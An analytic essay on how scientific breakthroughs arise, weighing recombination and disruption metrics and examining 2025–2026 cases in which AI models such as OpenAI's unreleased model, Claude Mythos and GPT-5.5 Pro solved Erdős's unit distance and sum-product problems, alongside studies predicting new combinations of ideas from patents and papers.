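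Novel work might be less disruptive only because some scientists prefer one style of work. To check, Li and colleagues compared two versions of 2,461 works, usually a conference paper and a later journal article. When the second version was more novel, it was on average less disruptive, by 0.0009 for each unit of novelty. The effect per unit is small, but papers often differ by dozens of units. A rise of 20 units would lower disruption by 0.018, the same as the gap they found between highly cited methods papers and less disruptive, highly cited theory papers.

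Two of the three had earlier reported the opposite. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, found that 61 per cent of highly atypical papers were disruptive, compared with 36 per cent of conventional ones. They used the median of each paper's journal-pair scores instead of the 10th percentile. Li and colleagues say that the median measures conventionality and that the earlier work blurred conventionality and novelty. They may be right, but then the sign of the relationship depends on which part of the reference list one measures. The correlation in the earlier study was also only 0.05 in size, which accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in disruption.

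### What a defender of recombination can answer

Longer reference lists could produce much of the negative relationship. One paper on crystal defects went from 11 references in its first version to 47 in its second. Each added reference gives later authors another chance to cite the paper together with one of its sources, which turns an a into a b, and it also adds to c. Both changes lower D if it is positive. The added references may also bring in unusual pairs of journals. To check whether citation habits distorted the result, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis using the distance between the two most distant fields in each paper's references. But adding references can only increase that distance or leave it unchanged.

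The breakthroughs are also more atypical than Li and colleagues suggest. The two lists contain 17 papers, counting the DNA paper once and leaving out one paper without a novelty score. Eight of the 17 have positive scores, about the same share as Uzzi found among ordinary papers of the 1980s and 1990s. All 17 score above −39.9, the average for highly cited theory papers. This may be partly because scores were closer to zero when there were fewer papers, and because a few extremely conventional papers can pull an average down. Still, the lists do not show that breakthroughs are unusually conventional.

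A newer paper can displace an older one in citations without anyone abandoning the older idea. Gödel's theorems remained valid after Turing. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz's 1995 discovery of a planet around a Sun-like star has a disruption score of 0.21, but its most-cited reference is a survey of double stars, partly by Mayor, which the discovery could not replace. Simulated annealing, a 1983 method for finding good solutions to hard problems, applied a procedure from the physics of hot materials to optimisation. It is a clear example of recombination, with a novelty score of 17.36, and is also one of the ten disruptive papers.

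This suggests that the two sides are partly answering different questions. Recombination describes where an idea came from, while displacement describes its effect on its predecessors, and an idea can both combine earlier ideas and displace them. Li and colleagues have good evidence against the narrower claim that combining distant fields is the best way to reach a breakthrough, but Turing could have combined ideas from within logic without this appearing in any journal pair.

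Disruption scores do not identify singletons either. In 1970 David Baltimore and Howard Temin separately found the enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and *Nature* printed their papers back to back. Baltimore's paper scores −0.47, in the least disruptive 1 per cent. Lin and colleagues treat the discovery as an easily reached part of the adjacent possible, and contrast it with James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which scores 0.96. But Temin had argued for years that RNA viruses make DNA copies of themselves, and most of his colleagues did not believe him. Watson and Crick were racing Linus Pauling and had rivals in London.

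The DNA paper also shows how sensitive such scores can be to errors in the data. Lin and colleagues say that it cites a chemistry journal together with the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Meteorological Society*, an extremely unusual pair. But Watson and Crick's short printed reference list contains no meteorology, so the database probably attached another article's references to theirs.

### Ideas that a language model finds improbable

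Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used the text of abstracts instead of journals and keywords, which are labels that other people attach to ideas. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. For example, if four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the product is 1/1,024 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1,024, or about 5.7. If the last word's probability were one in a million, the perplexity would be about 89.

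Zhang and Evans scored over two million papers with five openly available models, using only papers published after each model's training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. With Llama-3-8B, one of the five models, ordinary research articles averaged 9.15. The 33 papers that 11 scientists named when asked for surprising ones averaged 13.20. Papers behind *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 averaged 12.25, but 327 retracted research articles averaged almost the same, 12.09.

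In the natural and social sciences, papers with higher perplexity also appeared more often in both the most and the least prestigious 5 per cent of journals. Reviewers disagreed more about conference papers with higher perplexity and used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often. In the arts and humanities, however, papers with lower perplexity appeared in the more prestigious journals.

The word "transformative" in the title overstates this evidence. Most of the papers came out in 2023 or later, too recently for anyone to know which will change their fields, and the most perplexing ones received fewer early citations. The scores also partly reflect wording. Replacing up to ten words with synonyms changed an abstract's perplexity by nearly half a standard deviation, which Zhang and Evans consider small. One model gave review articles higher perplexity than original research, although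 a measure of surprising ideas should do the reverse.

If the measure tracks surprise, a system that writes only what it finds most probable will tend to miss the ideas that scientists later celebrate. But the 2024 breakthroughs that *Physics World* chose are, on average, only at the edge of the most perplexing quarter of papers. That quarter contains about 450,000 papers, so improbability alone is almost no help in choosing among them, and it does not distinguish breakthroughs from papers that will be retracted. A model that assigns an abstract a low probability might also still reach the idea if someone asked it the right question.

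### When everything is a recombination

A sceptic can object that step 3 is true only because it rules out so little. Every new English sentence recombines existing words, and every word recombines 26 letters, but the existence of the alphabet doesn't explain Darwin's theory. If a historian may choose how finely to divide an idea after seeing it, some division will always yield parts that existed before, so step 3 holds for every mistake as well as every discovery.

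The large studies have a similar problem. A measure based on journal pairs counts every paper that cites two journals as a combination, so a new concept can only appear as a combination too. Some researchers therefore distinguish new combinations from new concepts. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists’ performance* reserves "novelty" for unusual combinations of existing topics and notes that others use "originality" for the first appearance of a concept, theory or method. In these terms, Step 3 is the claim that breakthroughs need novelty but not originality, which none of the measures above can test.

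A testable version of the claim that breakthroughs are recombinations would need its ingredients and operations fixed in advance. Researchers would choose paradigm-level ideas by their effect on a field, without considering how they arose. For each idea, the permitted ingredients would come from textbooks, reviews and articles published before a set date, say five years before the idea. The permitted operations would be few, such as joining two methods, replacing one part with another, or applying a method to a new subject. The claim would be that, for most of these ideas, a specialist could state the central principle using only those ingredients and at most, say, three operations. It would be false if most of the ideas needed a concept or observation that was not among the permitted ingredients.

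Backpropagation for neural networks would pass the test, because the chain rule, gradient descent, hidden units and smooth units were all in print by 1965. Natural selection would probably pass too, since Malthus's work, breeders' knowledge and the idea that species change were all available in the 1830s. Energy conservation would fail for 1847 if Elkana was right that nobody yet had a clear concept of energy. The result for calculus depends on whether treating differencing as an operation with its own algebra counts as applying a method to a new subject. The people running the test would have to decide that before looking at Leibniz's work.

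## AI systems and people reaching the same results, 2025 and 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved several open mathematical problems using ideas published years earlier, and people or other AI systems soon reached the same or closely related results. These cases are better documented than the historical ones, and some records include the number of failed attempts. But it is harder to tell whether the solvers worked independently, because both may have used the same model, or the second may have known that a solution existed.

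### Erdős's grid

The main case is a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Among n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

A square grid is a good start. A 16 by 16 grid of points spaced one unit apart has 480 pairs at unit distance. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains how a finer grid gives more. If the spacing is 1/5, a point is one unit away from the point five steps along, and also from the point three steps along and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point far from the edges then has 12 neighbours at unit distance instead of four, and a 16 by 16 grid has 976 pairs.

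Other spacings work when a number is the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a spacing of 1/√65 gives a point up to 16 neighbours. These neighbours are more grid steps away, so more of them fall outside the grid, and a 16 by 16 grid has only 912 pairs. A 36 by 36 grid has 7,632 pairs with this spacing, compared with 6,456 with a spacing of 1/5.

The number 65 works because its prime factors, 5 and 13, can both be factored further in the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each prime gives four products, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, which represents a step four along and seven up. Rotating each of these steps by 90°, 180° and 270° brings the total to 16. Adding the prime 17 doubles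 the neighbours to 32, and adding 29 doubles them again to 64. Each doubling needs a larger prime than the last, which makes the steps longer. With 29 included, they have length √32,045, or about 179 grid squares, so the grid must be enormous.

For large n, the best grids have about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of the best possible arrangements, and most mathematicians agreed. They had some evidence in the lack of a better construction and in a proof by Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. But the best proven upper bound, from 1984, was n^(4/3), so arrangements with many more pairs had not been ruled out.

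### Fixed primes, growing fields

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014.

The arrangement replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A number field consists of the fractions, the roots of some polynomial equation, and every number obtained from them by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of coordinates needed to describe one of its members, so the Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2. In a field of high degree, the counterparts of whole numbers form a grid in a space of many dimensions, and the proof projects part of this grid onto the plane.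 A single prime can also split into more factors, up to as many as the degree, which provides many more choices.

The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and lets the degree grow. Let f be half the degree. The arrangement has at most Aᶠ points and at least ½Bᶠ unit-distance pairs for every point, where A and B do not depend on f. If n is Aᶠ, the number of pairs is at least

½ × (AB)ᶠ = ½ × n^(1 + log B / log A).

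With A = 1,000 and B = 2, for instance, the exponent would be 1.1 no matter how large f became. Each doubling of the number of neighbours multiplies the number of points needed by the same factor, whereas in Erdős's grid that factor keeps rising.

This works only if B is greater than 1, and in most sequences of fields it would not be, because the grid of whole-number counterparts becomes too sparse as the degree rises. The proof needs an infinite tower of fields, each containing the one below, in which the sparseness per dimension stays bounded. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that such towers exist. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortened version of the proof, which builds a tower from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 and uses 101 as the prime that breaks up. The resulting exponent exceeds 1 by only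 about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

Nobody could have noticed the effect by drawing examples. If C in Erdős's formula were 1, his excess would be 0.18 for n = 10¹⁰⁰, and it would fall below Sawin's 0.014 only when n had more than 10³⁰ digits. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement of 1,345 points made in a similar way to the new ones. It has 5,916 unit-distance pairs, fewer than the 7,632 in the grid, which has only 1,296 points.

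### Why people had missed it

Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. The ingredients of the disproof were also well known to number theorists. Coding theorists and sphere-packing researchers had used the towers, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar method to get elements of a field from primes that split. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow in a question about the plane.

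Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a human solver had to meet.

1. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem.
2. That person had to try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős had repeatedly said he believed.
3. They had to think it worth a long effort to extend Erdős's grid to other number fields.
4. They had to know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the towers, to see that existing theorems would finish the job.

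The fourth condition is hard to meet even for specialists in Erdős's problems. Bloom writes in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, a post of 31 May 2026, that he knows much less algebraic number theory than he would like.

Sawin describes a trap in the third condition. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and let the grid grow within it, but he calculates that this gives exactly Erdős's rate again, whichever field one chooses. Somebody who tried a field of degree 4 and then one of degree 6 would have seen no improvement and had no reason to continue. Unlike the partial circuits in Arthur and Polak's program, this partial step brought no reward, so a searcher who kept only improvements would have discarded it.

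The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman came close. At the suggestion of the mathematician Boris Alexeev, he looked briefly for a counterexample using families of number fields. He considered letting the degree increase but found the prospect "very scary" because such calculations take a long time and often fail. He therefore met the second and fourth conditions and part of the third, but not the first.

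Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 mathematicians gave the problem serious time. One in ten tried hard to disprove it, one in ten pursued other number fields, and one in twenty knew the necessary theory. If these traits were unrelated, the average number of mathematicians with all three would be 0.5, and the Poisson model would give a 39 per cent chance that anyone succeeded. If all 1,000 had been looking for a counterexample, the average would be 5 and the chance over 99 per cent. Few geometers study class field theory, so the traits were probably related, which would make both chances too high.

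Melanie Matchett Wood makes a similar claim without numbers. She believes that if somebody had assembled experts like the nine who wrote the remarks, asked them for a counterexample, and given them as much time as they spent studying the proof, they would have found one. Tsimerman's attempt suggests that this is optimistic, though he worked alone and not for long. The experts also formed their opinion after reading the answer, which Tsimerman warns makes a proof look obvious. But Wood adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group without the AI proof, so on her account people lacked attention to the problem.

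The model met the first condition easily, because OpenAI was running it on a collection of Erdős's problems. On the second, Arul Shankar, another of the nine, reports that most of the model's recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample. The public can read only a summary of that reasoning, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. The summary is weaker evidence of how the model reached the proof than Leibniz's Paris manuscripts are of how he reached calculus.

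### Hint length

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, at first believed the model had proved the conjecture, which he thought would have required a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. To make the difference precise, he describes a measure of difficulty that his research group has discussed, in which a proof is hard if an expert would need a long set of hints to reconstruct it.

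The length of the hints, k, is counted in bits, or yes-or-no choices. Length alone will not do, since an expert could skip a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests something like

2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time that the expert still needs after getting the hints. If one unit stands for an hour of work, a 3-bit hint that leaves 500 hours of work scores 508, and a 10-bit hint that leaves 40 hours scores 1,064. The shorter hint therefore gives the better estimate of the difficulty, although it leaves far more to do.

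For the unit distance problem he imagines three hints:

- Look for a counterexample.
- Take the best known construction and generalise it.
- Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded in size.

The third hint came from Sawin, who thought it would help a great deal but probably not reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers argues that the first hint, that the conjecture is false, is worth more than the single bit needed to choose between proving and disproving it, because he had thought about the problem himself and never considered that the conjecture might be false. If an expert gives a statement a 5 per cent chance of being false, learning that it is false carries log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, of information. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would still be fairly short. By contrast, he thinks that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem,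 on the number of different distances among n points, would need a much longer set, because it used several surprising ideas.

Hint length has the same weakness as counting steps in the adjacent possible. Somebody who knows the answer writes the hints, and a hint seems short to a person who knows which of its words matter. Tsimerman's experience is again a check on this. He had the first hint from Alexeev, the second came naturally to him as a number theorist, and he had thought of half of the third, yet he made no progress, so if the hints really were short, t was large.

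An experimenter can measure hint length directly by giving the same AI model different hints and comparing how often it succeeds. OpenAI found that its unreleased model solved the problem in about half of its runs at the largest budget. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5, which was already public, to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint.

### Claude's proof

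Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic employees said that their model Claude Mythos could also solve the problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, several copies of the model worked on the problem in isolation, one copy summarised their ideas, and other copies then each used the summary to work on the problem separately. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though Anthropic's employees said that it had also found OpenAI's route.

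Claude's proof, which Anthropic published as *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, establishes less than OpenAI's. It refutes only the strict form of Erdős's conjecture, in which the exponent exceeds 1 by at most a constant divided by log log n. It does not refute the looser form, in which the excess only has to shrink to zero as n grows.

| Construction | Excess of the exponent over 1 | As n grows |
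|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | C / log log n | Shrinks to zero |
| Claude's published proof | c × log log log n / log log n | Shrinks to zero, more slowly |
| OpenAI's proof, as Sawin improved it | 0.014 | Stays the same |

The mathematician Daniel Litt called Claude's result "a bit worse". A public project, *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, has used the proof-checking program Lean to verify the refutation of the strict form. The project credits the refutation to Levent Alpöge.

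The inequalities in Claude's proof are enough to refute the looser form of the conjecture, although the published conclusion was weaker. They apply to a box of whole-number counterparts in a field of degree d, and the proof makes the width of the box grow as d². If the width is instead a sufficiently large constant, the number of points is at most a constant to the power d, while the number of unit-distance pairs per point is still at least another constant, greater than 1, to the power d. This gives a fixed excess, as in OpenAI's proof. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* later described both constructions in a common framework.

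The detour is some evidence that Claude did not copy, just as Leibniz's forgotten halves are some evidence that he did not copy calculus from Newton. Someone working from OpenAI's proof would probably not have ended with a weaker theorem. But Claude's run was not independent in the way Wallace's essay was, because OpenAI had already announced that the conjecture was false and that number fields were the way to refute it. Anthropic's staff therefore knew that this problem, out of hundreds, was worth the effort, even if they told the model nothing.

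The second success is therefore good evidence that more than one AI system could produce the proof once somebody asked for it. Merton's kind of inevitability also requires that a second laboratory would have asked for it that month, and the second success is poor evidence of that.

### The sum-product conjecture

OpenAI's announcement also helped people make a discovery of their own. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10 in pairs, including each number with itself, gives 19 different sums, but multiplying them gives 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2, starting from 1, give 19 products but 55 sums. Erdős conjectured that as a set of numbers grows, the larger of these two counts must grow almost as fast as the square of the set's size.

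Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, refuted this before the end of May. They multiply a box of whole-number counterparts by a set of units, which are members of the field whose reciprocals are also whole-number counterparts. Multiplying two units gives another unit, so the products overlap heavily, and in a suitable tower of fields they overlap enough to contradict the conjecture. Their sketch of a version with explicit constants lowers the exponent only slightly, from 2 to about 1.99999913. The question remains open for ordinary whole numbers.

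The four mathematicians say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to revisit using fields of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested a short proof of one lemma, but they describe the main ideas as almost entirely human. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, tends to believe them, since people who had used AI would have boasted about it. It concludes that the ideas already existed, but the right combination was hard to find and algebraic number theory is not a standard tool for such questions.

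The second result drew on the first, so this was not a simultaneous discovery, but it does show how much the first result helped as a hint. Mathematicians had worked on the sum-product problem for half a century. Four people found the final construction, which needed less number theory than the unit distance proof, within eleven days of learning that number fields of growing degree were useful.

Alpöge then announced that an agent based on Claude Mythos had also proved the theorem, using the same basic construction as the human proof. Alexeev obtained another proof from GPT-5.5 Pro, but his prompt supplied the unit distance proof and told the model to use the same approach.

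Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, ran a cleaner test, using a version of the model dated 23 April, before either result was public, with web search switched off. He asked it in turn for a plan, a proof and a critical review. It produced a correct proof in seven of eight runs, and in the eighth it identified a gap it could not close. With only eight runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 99 per cent.

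Huang compared ten proofs: the human one, Alexeev's, Alpöge's and his own seven. All ten begin with a tower of fields in which the sparseness stays bounded. Eight then multiply units by whole-number counterparts, though they mostly differ in how they prevent different multiplications from giving the same answer. The other two use no units and instead take every whole-number counterpart inside a specially shaped region. The shared beginning suggests that the problem itself leads solvers to the towers, since GPT-5.5 Pro could not have read about the unit distance result. But a single model produced seven of the proofs, so they are weaker evidence than proofs from seven separate solvers would be.

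Huang also gave the model a large hint by telling it that somebody had recently proved the theorem and that mathematicians accepted the proof. Huang replies that an experimenter could remove the hint by asking for both a proof and a disproof, at about twice the cost. The model would then not be told whether the statement was true or false, but it would still be told that a proof existed.

That assurance can matter a great deal. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price began trying Erdős's problems on GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little progress if they said that nobody knew the answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, they learned to prompt it so that it treated a problem as easier than it was. People also respond to news that a problem has a solution, as the sum-product proof shows. With a model, though, an experimenter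 can say this about an unsolved problem, and repeat it for every problem on a list.

### Three hours and eighteen minutes

In another case, the two teams were unaware of each other and neither had seen an answer, but they used the same model. Both worked on unclonable encryption, which aims to encrypt a message so that a thief cannot split the encrypted message into two versions that both reveal the original once the key becomes known. It relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern form of the problem in 2019. Existing schemes were either inefficient or needed extra assumptions to be secure.

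Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that two papers claimed to remove both limitations on the same day in 2026. Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara and Amit Sahai of UCLA submitted theirs at 10:35 a.m. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Both credited the core ideas to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Neither paper had been peer reviewed, but two specialists in the field found the results convincing.

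The two teams used the model differently. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time, checked its progress, and redirected it when necessary. Ananth and Sahai used a system built in Los Angeles that makes models propose solutions and criticise them. But Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question earlier that month at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Because both teams started with the same question and relied mainly on the same model to solve it, their simultaneous discovery lacked almost everything that usually makes one surprising. Ananth was not surprised, since anyone could have asked the same model.

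The two papers appeared so close together partly by luck. Ragavan said a little over two weeks had passed since the idea formed. If each paper had been equally likely to appear at any moment in 15 days, the chance of a gap of 3 hours and 18 minutes or less would have been about 2 per cent, or perhaps 7 per cent if only working hours count. A gap of five days would have been unremarkable and probably would not have attracted a journalist.

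Teams that use the same AI model also violate the Poisson model's assumption that searchers fail independently. Suppose an AI model solves a problem in 90 per cent of its runs. If ten teams each run it once, about nine will succeed, and the discovery will look inevitable. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, all ten teams will fail, and the discovery will look out of reach. The ten teams provide little more information than one team running the model ten times, so the number of multiples measures how many people heard the question and had access to the same model.

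Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, so the model supplied something he had lacked, though part of it was already known. Just before submitting, Ananth remembered seeing his system's first construction somewhere. Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier that year. The new contribution was a proof that the construction was secure in the stronger sense. Broadbent said that in hindsight this was an obvious thing to look into.

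### Hundreds of attempts

Successes like these come from a much larger number of attempts, which is known for some projects. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind described running Aletheia, a research system built on the company's Gemini models, on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Quanta Magazine reports that the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. An earlier version of the team's table listed five new solutions and eight old ones, so the team apparently reclassified one new solution as old.

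The team also graded the answers that had passed its automatic check. Of the 200 that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading of the question or a trivial version of it. Only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős intended.

In May a different DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem tried. At $300 each, the 353 attempts would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The team attempted only problems already written in formal logic, so that a computer could check the proofs.

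| Project | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, January 2026 | 700 problems | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| DeepMind's second team, May 2026 | 353 problems | 9 new solutions | 2.5% |
| Unit distance, OpenAI's model rerun at its largest budget | Repeated runs on one problem | About half | About 50% |
| Sum-product, Huang | 8 runs on one theorem | 7 correct proofs | 88% |

The two high rates come from problems that had already been solved, so they measure how reliably a model can repeat a success. The two low rates measure how often a model succeeds on a list that nobody has sorted by difficulty. OpenAI has not said how many other problems were in the collection that included the unit distance problem. Wood points out that the published proof also omits all the times that AI systems claimed a proof and were wrong.

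Nine of the 13 problems that Aletheia resolved already had solutions, which is strong evidence that overlooked results are common in this area of mathematics. Historians would call a new proof of such a result a rediscovery if its author had not read the old one, but they can seldom tell whether an AI system encountered the old proof in training. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős's problem 333. A few hours later, another user of the website found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. GPT-5.2 may have worked out the answer, or its training data may have included the paper or something that drew on it.

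Wood raises the same difficulty about the unit distance proof, which did not cite several closely related works. Colleagues assume that a mathematician who leaves out earlier work did not know it, but they cannot assume this about a model trained on most of the literature, which is in some sense familiar with all of it. Historians could check Leibniz's independence against the books he owned and the dates of his notes. For most models the equivalent records are secret, and even a complete list of training texts would not show which ones contributed to an answer.

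### An unpublished answer

The best protection against this problem is to test the AI on a question whose answer exists but has never been public. One such test, in biology, came in February 2025, when Google presented its AI co-scientist, a set of programs based on Gemini that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria came to be in many different species. These pieces build their own protein shells but lack the tails that a virus needs to get into a cell.

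Penadés's group had found, but not published, that the shells pick up tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and that each kind of tail lets them enter different hosts. Penadés gave the co-scientist a page of background and the question his group had answered. Two days later it returned a ranked list of hypotheses, with his group's answer at the top.

This resembles the case of Cavendish's notebooks. The objection is that the answer was less hidden than it seemed, because in 2023 the same group had published a paper reporting that the shells take tails from phages. The remaining step was to suppose that they can take tails from phages of several species, which would explain their wide range. Penadés accepted that the pieces were all in print, but said the system had put them together.

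His defence is reasonable, since the group itself had been slow to take the step after 2023. But the people who wrote the question already knew the answer. They chose the one fact that needed explaining, the wide range of hosts, from everything they knew about these pieces of DNA, and that choice was a hint even if the page did not mention tails. The system also only had to propose the hypothesis, whereas the laboratory had shown it was true by testing which tails the shells accept and which bacteria they can then enter.

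## Whether access to the literature is enough for paradigm-level ideas

Penadés gave the AI co-scientist a question that he had already answered. Steps 4 and 5 of the argument require more, because a system that reached paradigm-level ideas by reading would also have to find the question, or at least notice which existing ideas belong together. Researchers can test part of this by limiting a system to literature published before a certain date and checking whether it identifies the combinations of ideas that people made later.

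### Whether text shows the next combination

Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, ran such a test on 1.3 million European patents. Each patent carries codes from an international classification of technologies. The group used about 7,200 codes, each covering a field about as broad as rechargeable batteries, and tried to predict which pairs of codes would appear together on a patent for the first time.

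They added the codes to a language model's vocabulary and trained the model on patent titles and abstracts with the codes attached. The model represents each word or code, in each context, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Codes that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. To score a pair of codes, they compared every vector for one with every vector for the other and averaged the closest 1 per cent, so two technologies could match on just one of their uses.

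In the strictest test, they scored pairs of codes using patents from 2019 to 2023 and checked the scores against patents from 2024. The successes were the new pairings that most exceeded what the popularity of the two codes would explain. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 94 per cent of the time. For a model about 25 times larger, without the codes in its vocabulary, the figure was 83 to 86 per cent.

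The signal also appears early. Codes that were first combined in 2023 were already more alike than random codes in 2006, and on average they grew more alike until they were combined. The signal emerges only across thousands of patents, most of them by inventors who were not considering the combination. It supports step 2 in a way that lists of multiples cannot, because it shows ingredients becoming more alike before anyone combines them. It also supports step 4, since only a reader of the whole record could see it.

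Some of the early similarity may exist only because the two subjects were always closely related. Fenoaltea and colleagues also concede that their tests on years before 2024 are not strictly out of sample, because of when the models' training data ended. The 17-year lead is therefore less certain than the 2024 result.

A figure of 94 per cent also makes the method sound closer to finding the answer than it is. The 7,200 codes form about 26 million pairs. If 20 million of these had never appeared together, the 0.005 per cent that the test counted as successes would be 1,000 pairs. On average, 6 per cent of the failures, or 1.2 million pairs, would rank above a success. Many successes could still be near the top of the list, but the list would be very long. A pair of codes is also not an invention, just as having a boat and an early steam engine was not the same as having a steamboat.

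Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to find combinations of ideas that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to think of. They used a language model to reduce 16,068 papers about language models to short statements of method, then grouped the statements into 273 recurring building blocks. A company that develops research tools funded the work, and two of the group co-founded that company.

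One small model learned which blocks tend to occur in the same paper, which gives a coherence score. Another learned which blocks tend to belong to the same researcher's work, and so estimates whether any group of authors is well placed to propose a given combination. The ranking joins the two:

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

with both quantities measured in standard deviations from the average. Take one combination with a coherence of 2 and an unavailability of 1, and another with 0.5 and 3. If β is 0.4, the first wins by 1.6 to 1.5. If β is 0.6, the second wins by 2.0 to 1.4.

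To test the scores, the group rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025. That left 191 blocks, which form 1,143,135 combinations of three. They compared the 10,000 highest-scoring combinations with the 2,424 that appeared in papers from 2025. Of these, 1,411 were new, meaning no earlier paper had contained all three blocks.

| Weight on unavailability (β) | 2025 combinations recovered, of 2,424 | Entirely new ones among them, of 1,411 |
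|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21 | 12 |
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0, the list recovered 72 per cent of the combinations that earlier papers had already used and 2 per cent of the entirely new ones, so it mostly predicted that researchers would reuse existing combinations. The list that did best on new combinations contained 40 of them, or one in every 250 suggestions.

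This test is unfair to the method in one respect, because it credits only ideas that people had within a year, and the method is meant to find ideas that people would miss. The method has at least one striking hit, *Judge Decoding*, a 2025 paper on making language models generate text faster, which rises from rank 1,489 to first when β reaches 0.5. But Artiles and colleagues picked that example after seeing the results.

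### Whether AI makes distant combinations cheaper

People who pay for research decide where such systems look, and profit may draw them towards safe ideas or bold ones. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, built a model of that choice. A firm combines two ideas that lie a distance d apart. A larger distance makes success less likely but more valuable. In their simulation, the basic yearly rate of success is

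0.1 × e^(−d/(1 + 2α)),

where α is the share of research tasks that AI performs. Without AI, this is 3.7 per cent at a distance of 1 and 1.4 per cent at a distance of 2. With nearly every task automated, the figures are 7.2 and 5.1 per cent. AI roughly doubles the rate for the nearer combination and nearly quadruples it for the farther one.

A successful firm earns monopoly profits until a rival replaces it. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, the monopoly is worth ten years' profit if rivals succeed at a rate of 5 per cent a year, and four years' profit if they succeed at 20 per cent. If rivals became equally faster after every project, the rewards for near and distant projects would shrink in the same proportion. But the model assumes that a distant success opens more opportunities for followers, so it attracts more rivals and its monopoly ends sooner.

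The two forces work against each other. In the main simulation, firms choose more distant combinations until AI performs about 80 per cent of the tasks, then shift back towards nearer ones. With other plausible values, they shift back at about 25 per cent. This shift happens only if distant successes help followers more than near ones do.

The model assumes that AI helps more with distant ideas, so its results are not evidence that AI finds them. It also assumes that distant combinations bring larger advances, which the findings on displacement call into question. A paradigm-level idea also rarely earns a monopoly. Scientists who follow a pioneer cite the earlier work, so a researcher may gain from opening a field to rivals, whereas a firm in this model loses.

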